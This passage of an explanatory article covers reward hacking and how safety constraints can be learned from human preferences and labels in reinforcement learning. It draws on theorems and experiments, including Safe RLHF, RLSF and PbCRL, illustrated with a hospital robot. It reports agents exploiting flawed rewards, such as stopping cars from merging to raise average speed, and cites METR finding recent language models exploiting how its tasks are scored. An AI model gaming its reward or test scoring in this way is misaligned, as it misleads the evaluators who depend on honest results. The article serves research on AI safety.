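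| Stops and gives way | 10 | 10 |
| Squeezes past in half of all shifts, gives way in the rest | 5 | 5 |

The learned reward overrates slowing down, but it ranks the three basic policies correctly, so it is unhackable as long as those are the only ones available. If the robot can also mix policies, training could move it from the policy in the last row to the one in the second. This would raise the learned return from 5 to 6 and cut the true return from 5 to 1.

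The main theorem shows that such a pair of policies always exists among all randomised policies, unless the two rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them rates all policies equally. This is because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward has one direction in which its return increases fastest. Unless those directions coincide, some change to the policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

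Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even among policies that already score well on the learned reward. In the example, a robot that gives way in 80 percent of shifts and merely slows down in the rest has a learned return of 9.2 and a true return of 8.2. A robot that gives way in 90 percent and squeezes past in the rest scores 9 on both. The worse policy again has the higher learned return, though the loss in true return is now only 0.8.

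The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but not that training will make it or that the harm will be large. In the example, a robot that fully maximises the learned reward always gives way, which is also the best policy under the true reward. In the stairwell example, the robot that maximised the learned reward stayed at the top of the stairs. Both pairs of rewards are hackable, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them.

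With a finite list of policies, some simplifications of the reward are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two choices, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A neural network can usually represent a continuous range of policies, so a developer can't rely on having a finite list.

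The theorem also applies when the robot is restricted to familiar actions, as long as it can still mix those actions, unless the two rewards happen to agree in this smaller problem. The restriction can still reduce how much the robot loses. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be best treated as aids to training a policy instead of as specifications to optimise, but they add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

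### Do more capable agents make it worse?

A more capable agent finds policies that earn more reward, but whether this helps depends on what the reward measures. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed, handwritten rewards for controlling traffic, setting rules during an epidemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game.

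For five of the nine rewards, the true return fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases, the fall was sudden and the agent began to behave in a qualitatively different way. One agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was supposed to keep journeys short, but its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let the cars join, which slowed the others a little, but agents with larger networks stopped them from joining at all.

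If the reward is average speed, it can be higher when one car never merges. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 30 m/s and have to slow to 25 m/s to let one more in, after which all 20 travel at 25 m/s. If the last car waits at the side instead, the average speed is 19 × 30/20 = 28.5 m/s, but its driver never reaches their destination.

Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. Finer control over a car's acceleration barely changed the flawed reward but lowered the true one. In the Atari game, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

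The other four rewards did no such harm. One rewarded an Atari pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger neural networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more. The kind of mistake seems to matter, though nine cases are too few to settle the question. Only one of the four rewards that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly led to worse results, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong quantity or measured only part of the road network. A nurse who can't see behind a pillar makes the second kind of mistake.

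These rewards were hand-written and fixed, so the results apply only indirectly to learned preferences. A developer can refit a learned reward model when the agent's behaviour changes, if someone notices. But Pan and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games in which agents optimising a fixed learned reward got high predicted scores but low real ones. The sudden changes are a good reason to collect new comparisons whenever a hospital installs a larger network in its robot, even if the reward model is the same and the old robot behaved well.

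Recent evidence comes mostly from language models. Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data have not solved reward hacking and can make it worse. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It has found recent models exploiting the way its tasks are scored, so its estimates for them depend on whether those runs count as successes or failures. The cheating may not have come from learning from preferences, since a model rewarded by automatic tests could learn to cheat in the same way.

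## Can preferences supply the constraints?

People can often recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to write a cost function for it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. A reward for reaching the destination quickly is easy to write, but the cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every other dangerous manoeuvre, and take account of all the cars and pedestrians nearby. The right rule can also change with the conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes cars merging on a motorway, where a gap that is safe in slow, dense traffic and good weather is too small at high speed in bad weather.

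A developer in this position can still train her robot under a budget, but she has to learn the cost function from people. She can infer it from what experts avoid or from people's judgements of the robot's own behaviour.

### Inferring a rule from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a rule from demonstrations by someone who obeys it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world there is a lion on it, which the simulator leaves out. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. Since the reward favours the lower bridge but the expert avoids it, the program infers that it is forbidden, without any information about lions.

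The inference assumes that the expert chooses among the permitted trajectories with probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{permitted}}e^{\beta r(\tau')}},$$

where r(τ) is the trajectory's return and β measures how consistently the expert picks the best one. The program looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose a porter steers the hospital robot by hand on ten trips. The stairwell shortcut has a return of 10, the main corridor 9 and a detour through the basement 5. He takes the corridor every time. With β = 1, the probability of this depends on which routes are permitted:

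| Forbidden routes | Probability of ten corridor trips |
|---|---|
| none | about 0.000002 |
| stairwell | 83% |
| stairwell and basement | 100% |

Forbidding the stairwell explains nearly everything in the demonstrations. Forbidding the basement as well fits slightly better, but the porter probably avoided the basement just because it was slow. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a term that favours small constraints. Without it, a program could always explain the demonstrations by forbidding every place the expert didn't go. Even with it, several different constraints may fit equally well, according to the survey.

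For robots with continuous positions and speeds, a neural network rates how likely each state-action pair is to be permitted. The program trains a policy under the current constraint, then lowers the ratings of pairs that the policy visits more often than the expert does. It repeats these two steps until the policy behaves like the expert.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether constraints inferred from expert demonstrations could prevent reward hacking. Their agent moves around a rectangular track and earns a reward of 3 each time it enters a tile marked with a dollar sign. It is supposed to go round clockwise, but an agent trained on the reward alone repeatedly steps off one of these tiles and back onto it, earning more than the expert. With a constraint inferred from the expert's laps, the agent matched the expert's performance. The hospital robot that carries one parcel back and forth has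 a similar fault, so a few demonstrations by a porter doing the rounds properly might correct it. However, an imitation method that also used the known reward did equally well on the track, so this experiment doesn't show that the agent needed a separate constraint.

The method makes the demanding assumptions that the reward is known, each action has only one possible outcome, and the rule is absolute. During training, though, the rule is only approximate. The network's ratings are strictly between 0 and 1, so every policy has some cost and none could meet a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore used a very small positive budget.

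Someone must also be able to demonstrate the task. Chirra and colleagues note that this is difficult when a robot's body is very different from a person's. But a nurse who couldn't steer the hospital robot could still tell whether it had driven dangerously.

### Judging behaviour as safe or unsafe

Comparisons alone cannot set a limit, so some methods also have people label behaviour as safe or unsafe. The two nurses ranked three passing distances identically but disagreed about whether they were acceptable, so they would give each clip opposite labels.

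*Safe RLHF*, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, uses both kinds of judgement. People compare answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness, and they label each answer safe or unsafe. The program fits a reward model to the first set of comparisons and a cost model to the second set and the labels. Let $\hat C$ be the learned cost of an answer, or of a robot's trajectory, and let ε be 1 if the label is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The labels add this term to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

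$$L_{\text{safe}}=-\sum\big[\,\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\hat C)+(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\hat C)\,\big].$$

Here σ is the logistic function. The term treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero, exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training therefore pushes the costs of safe answers below zero and those of unsafe answers above it. The language model then learns to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

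*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) compares a model trained with Safe RLHF to one trained with the paper's own variant, which uses the same kind of reward and cost models but fits the model directly to comparisons instead of using reinforcement learning. The limit on average cost was 0.

| Training | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
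| Helpfulness comparisons, no constraint | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Direct fitting with a constraint | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Safe RLHF stayed far below the limit and lost most of the reward. The comparison of methods is only rough, though, because the models started from different versions of the underlying language model. Learned models also did the scoring, so the costs are estimates.

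The last row meets the limit only on average. Its costs vary by about 16.7 around the mean. If that figure is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, the cost model would class about 49 percent of the answers as unsafe because their cost is positive.

### Learning from labels without comparing costs

Chirra and colleagues' method, *Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback* (RLSF), learns the cost from only safe/unsafe labels. The developer supplies the reward and the budget, and a person watches a trajectory and labels each segment. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The program learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state-action pair.

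RLSF gives every step the label of its segment, and assigns a cost of 1 to any step that occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The more obvious approach is to multiply the steps' probabilities of being safe to get the segment's probability, but this makes training unstable when segments are long. If the network rates every step of a 1,000-step shift as 99 percent likely to be safe, the shift gets a probability of only 0.004 percent.

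This makes the learned cost too high in some places. Suppose the robot passes through a harmless corridor in 100 labelled shifts, and in 60 of them it later enters the stairwell. The corridor appears in more unsafe shifts than safe ones, so the program gives it a cost of 1. Shorter segments reduce this error, and labelling single steps removes it, but the nurse must then give far more labels. To reduce her work, the program shows her only trajectories that contain enough unfamiliar states, so she labels fewer as the robot's behaviour settles down.

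In one of Chirra and colleagues' tests, a simulated robot had to reach a series of targets while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 40. RLSF earned a return of 24.65, close to the 26.16 earned by the best agent with known costs, and its true cost of 35.1 was under the limit. But this test used a label for every step, because the robot touched the small obstacles only briefly. A program generated the labels from the true costs.

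*PreSa*, the method in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, uses no cost model. Errors in separately learned reward and cost models can add up over a long task, so PreSa fits the policy directly to recorded clips. People compare the clips by how well the robot does its task and label each one safe or unsafe, but they don't have to compare the clips' costs.

PreSa uses the policy itself to predict the labels. In the simplest version, if the new policy is twice as likely as a reference policy to produce a clip, the clip's score is ln 2, and its predicted probability of being safe is σ(ln 2), or 67 percent. Training fits the policy to the task comparisons under the constraint that the recorded labels have an average probability of at least δ. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

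This is a limit on how well the policy classifies old clips, which doesn't directly limit how often the robot will do something unsafe. If δ is 90 percent, the policy could classify nine clips in ten almost perfectly and get the tenth entirely wrong. Still, the experiments are encouraging. PreSa matched or exceeded the safety of methods that had access to the true costs. On driving tasks with feedback from real people, it completed more of the task and drove safely more often than a version of Safe RLHF adapted for control.

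### Why a good ranking can miss a broken budget

A cost model can rank trajectories well and still let a robot exceed its cost budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) attributes this to the distribution of the learned costs. True costs often have a long tail because one violation leads to others. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle is likely to remain among hazards for some time. A standard Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, with the worst cases too close to the rest.

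Suppose the budget is 20 steps in the stairwell zone per shift. The hospital robot spends no time there in 90 percent of shifts and 250 steps there in the other 10 percent, so its average is 25. The cost model gives clean shifts a score of −1 and bad shifts a score of 5. It ranks them correctly and classifies every shift correctly. But its average is

$$0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times 5=-0.4,$$

which is below the learned limit of zero. Training therefore treats the robot as safe, although it is 25 percent over budget. To be proportional to the true excess, the score for a bad shift would have to be (250 − 20)/20 = 11.5.

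The standard loss does little to raise the score from 5 to 11.5, because at a score of 5 the label contributes only 0.007 to the loss.

Li and colleagues' method, *Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (PbCRL), changes the part of the loss that deals with unsafe trajectories:

$$L_{\text{safe}}^{\text{DZ}}=-\sum\big[\,\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\hat C)+(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)\,\big].$$

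The positive number δ, which is unrelated to PreSa's δ, sets the width of a *dead zone* above the limit. An unsafe trajectory's loss now becomes small only when its score is well above δ, rather than well above zero. With δ = 5, a bad shift with a score of 5 contributes 0.69 to the loss instead of 0.007, so training keeps raising its score.

Li and colleagues prove that if training starts from the same scores and takes steps of the same size, the dead zone gives every unsafe trajectory a higher score than the standard loss would. The learned costs therefore have a heavier tail. The proof doesn't establish that the tail has the right weight. In the proof's setting, the dead zone adds less than δ to any score, so the choice of δ matters:

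| Score for a bad shift | Average learned cost | Within the learned limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (standard loss) | −0.4 | yes |
| just under 6 (δ = 1) | about −0.3 | yes |
| just under 10 (δ = 5) | about 0.1 | no |
| 11.5 (proportional to the true excess) | 0.25 | no |

PbCRL starts with a fixed δ, typically 1, then adjusts it while the policy trains to match the predicted share of unsafe trajectories to the share that people label unsafe. This share measures how often things go wrong, but not how badly. In the example, it is 10 percent in every row of the table, so the developer could not use the adjustment to determine which row was right.

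Labels on borderline shifts would help more. If costs add up over steps, and a clean shift scores −1 while one with 250 steps in the zone scores 5, the boundary between safe and unsafe falls at about 42 steps. If a nurse labelled a shift with 30 steps as unsafe, the developer would learn that the boundary was too high. A developer who collects only clean shifts and disasters would not find this out.

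PbCRL also rewards the cost model for spreading out its scores, because a policy learns slowly when all costs are nearly equal. On the navigation task, this extra term raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4 with almost no change in the final cost. Raising the term's weight to ten times the chosen value cut the return to 6.5. The weight has to be small because doubling every score quadruples the variance, so a large weight rewards the cost model for inflating the scores without limit.

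### How well does PbCRL keep to the true budget?

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with an agent given the true costs, the standard Bradley–Terry cost model, and RLSF. The table covers three simulated navigation tasks. In Goal, the robot must reach a target; in Push, it must move a box to a target; and in Button, it must press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles. Each collision has a cost of 1.

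| Method | Goal return | Goal cost (limit 20) | Push return | Push cost (limit 35) | Button return | Button cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs known | 23.5 | 20.7 | 4.8 | 36.2 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Standard cost model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 41.9 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 34.9 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 20.1 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

The standard model's agent exceeded the true limit by 20 to 35 percent on all three tasks. On Button, its average learned cost was −0.5, within the learned limit of zero, but its true cost was 27 percent over the true limit. Testing accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the standard model was right 82 percent of the time on this task, compared with 80 percent for PbCRL.

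PbCRL stayed within the limit on average in all three tasks. Its return was nearly as high as that of the agent with the true costs on Goal, but about a third lower on Push. The agent with the true costs went slightly over the limit on two tasks, so Lagrangian training meets a budget only approximately even when the cost is exactly right. PbCRL's costs on Goal varied by about 2 between its five training runs, so single runs may well have come close to the limit or exceeded it.

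RLSF's poor returns seem to contradict Chirra and colleagues' own test of it on a similar task. The labels are probably the main difference. Li and colleagues attribute the poor returns to feedback on long stretches of behaviour, which makes the learned cost too high, whereas Chirra and colleagues had used a label for every step. The limit was also 20 instead of 40.

The standard model isn't always unsafe. Li and colleagues also tested three walking and running robots with speed limits. On one of them, Walker2d, the standard model kept the cost at 4.91 under a limit of 5 and earned more reward than PbCRL. To make the standard model safer on Goal, they trained it with a stricter limit. They report that this lowered the true cost but gave a worse balance between reward and safety. They add that a developer who has only people's labels doesn't know the true limit, so she can't tell how much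 to tighten it.

The experiments made learning easier than it would be in a hospital. A program produced all the labels for the robots from the true costs, with no mistakes. Most of the recorded trajectories came from an agent trained with the true costs, and a developer without a cost function could not train such an agent. Each method had 20,000 queries. Answering them at ten seconds each would take a nurse about 56 hours, or longer if the nurse had to watch whole episodes.

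Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume error-free feedback. Mistakes could undo much of the benefit, because they lower the highest costs. If people mislabel 10 percent of clearly unsafe shifts at random, the standard loss is lowest when those shifts score ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, no matter how long the robot spent in the stairwell.

### Using a learned rule in a new task

A constraint and a penalty can explain the same demonstrations and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the shorter of two paths passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer path, so a program could learn either that the state is forbidden or that it carries a penalty of 1 + η, for any positive η.

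With η = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5. In the original task, the shorter path is worth 8.5 after the penalty, so both programs choose the longer one. If the longer path becomes slower and earns only 8, the program with the constraint still takes it, but the program with the penalty switches to the shorter path, which is still worth 8.5.

| Longer path earns | Shorter path after penalty | Choice with penalty | Choice with constraint |
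|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.5 | longer | longer |
| 8 | 8.5 | shorter | longer |

The parked beds in the hospital caused the same reversal with a hand-written penalty. If the porter was avoiding the top of the stairs, the constraint is clearly better. If he was only avoiding a corridor where patients were asleep, the penalty may be better, since a robot with urgent medicine should probably use that corridor when the other is blocked. The original demonstrations fit both explanations, so the developer has to decide which kind of rule applies.

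Some researchers doubt that a separate constraint is worth learning. The survey recounts an argument that Hugessen and colleagues made in 2024. For a fixed multiplier λ, the reward r and the cost c affect the policy only through the combination

$$\bar r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda c(s,a).$$

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, can learn this combination directly. The program can then train a policy on it without solving a constrained problem, which makes training more stable. According to the survey, however, the combined reward is harder to reuse. Separating c from r requires the right multiplier, and finding it amounts to solving the constrained problem.

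The argument is strongest when the robot will keep doing the same job in the same place. The lap track result fits this view, since the imitation method did as well there as the inferred constraint. But the imitation method failed when Anwar and colleagues took constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot and applied them to two others, one with a different body and task and one with two legs disabled. Only the constraints from their own method led to expert-level performance. Those from the imitation method prevented all violations but forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. This is evidence that a carefully learned constraint can transfer, but it doesn't test the combined reward, because Anwar and colleagues applied what each method had learned as a constraint.

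Chirra and colleagues also reused a learned cost on a robot with a different body. They left the first robot's acceleration and speed out of the cost model's inputs, so the learned cost depended only on things such as the distance to obstacles. On the navigation task, the new robot earned a reward of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 at a cost of 40.9 when it trained with the true cost.

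That choice would be wrong for a rule about braking. A porter driving at 2 m/s on a dry floor stays at least 2 m from walls, because he couldn't stop in time if he were closer. A program may therefore learn "at 2 m/s, stay at least 2 m from walls", which combines the real rule with the robot's stopping distance on a dry floor. On the wet floor, where the robot needs 4 m to stop, the learned rule would let it get too close to avoid a crash. A rule about where the stairs are transfers more easily, because it doesn't depend on how the robot moves.

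### What a guarantee covers when the cost is learned

The guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning all take the cost as given. When a developer learns the cost, they apply to her estimate. For a shift of T steps, with both costs in the same units,

$$\text{true cost}=\text{learned cost}+T\,e(\pi),$$

where e(π) is the average amount by which the learned cost is too low on the steps that policy π takes. Suppose the robot meets a learned budget of 20 exactly, and the learned cost is too low by an average of 0.005 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the true cost is 25. A small error on the recorded shifts is not much reassurance, because over-optimisation can lead the new policy to places where the learned cost is too low.

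Li and colleagues prove that PbCRL converges to a locally optimal policy for the problem with the learned constraint. The theorem doesn't bound the true cost, so only the experiments provide evidence that PbCRL stays within the real budget.

An RLSF theorem shows that if every label is correct, any policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. With correct labels, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so the program always gives it a cost of 1. The only possible errors are harmless steps with a cost of 1, like the corridor in the earlier example, so the learned cost is never too low.

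But the proof requires labelled examples of every state-action pair and exact counts of how often each appears in safe and unsafe segments. To provide these, the robot would have to visit the top of the stairs during training, preferably in a simulator. In practice, a neural network replaces the counts and has to extrapolate to unlabelled states. On one of Chirra and colleagues' tasks, RLSF's true cost averaged 41.3, above the limit of 40, though the best agent with known costs also reached 41.7.

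A hospital can check the finished policy without trusting the cost model by asking nurses to label new shifts. If they find none unsafe among 300 independent shifts, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of shifts are unsafe, provided the nurses can see everything that matters and conditions stay the same.
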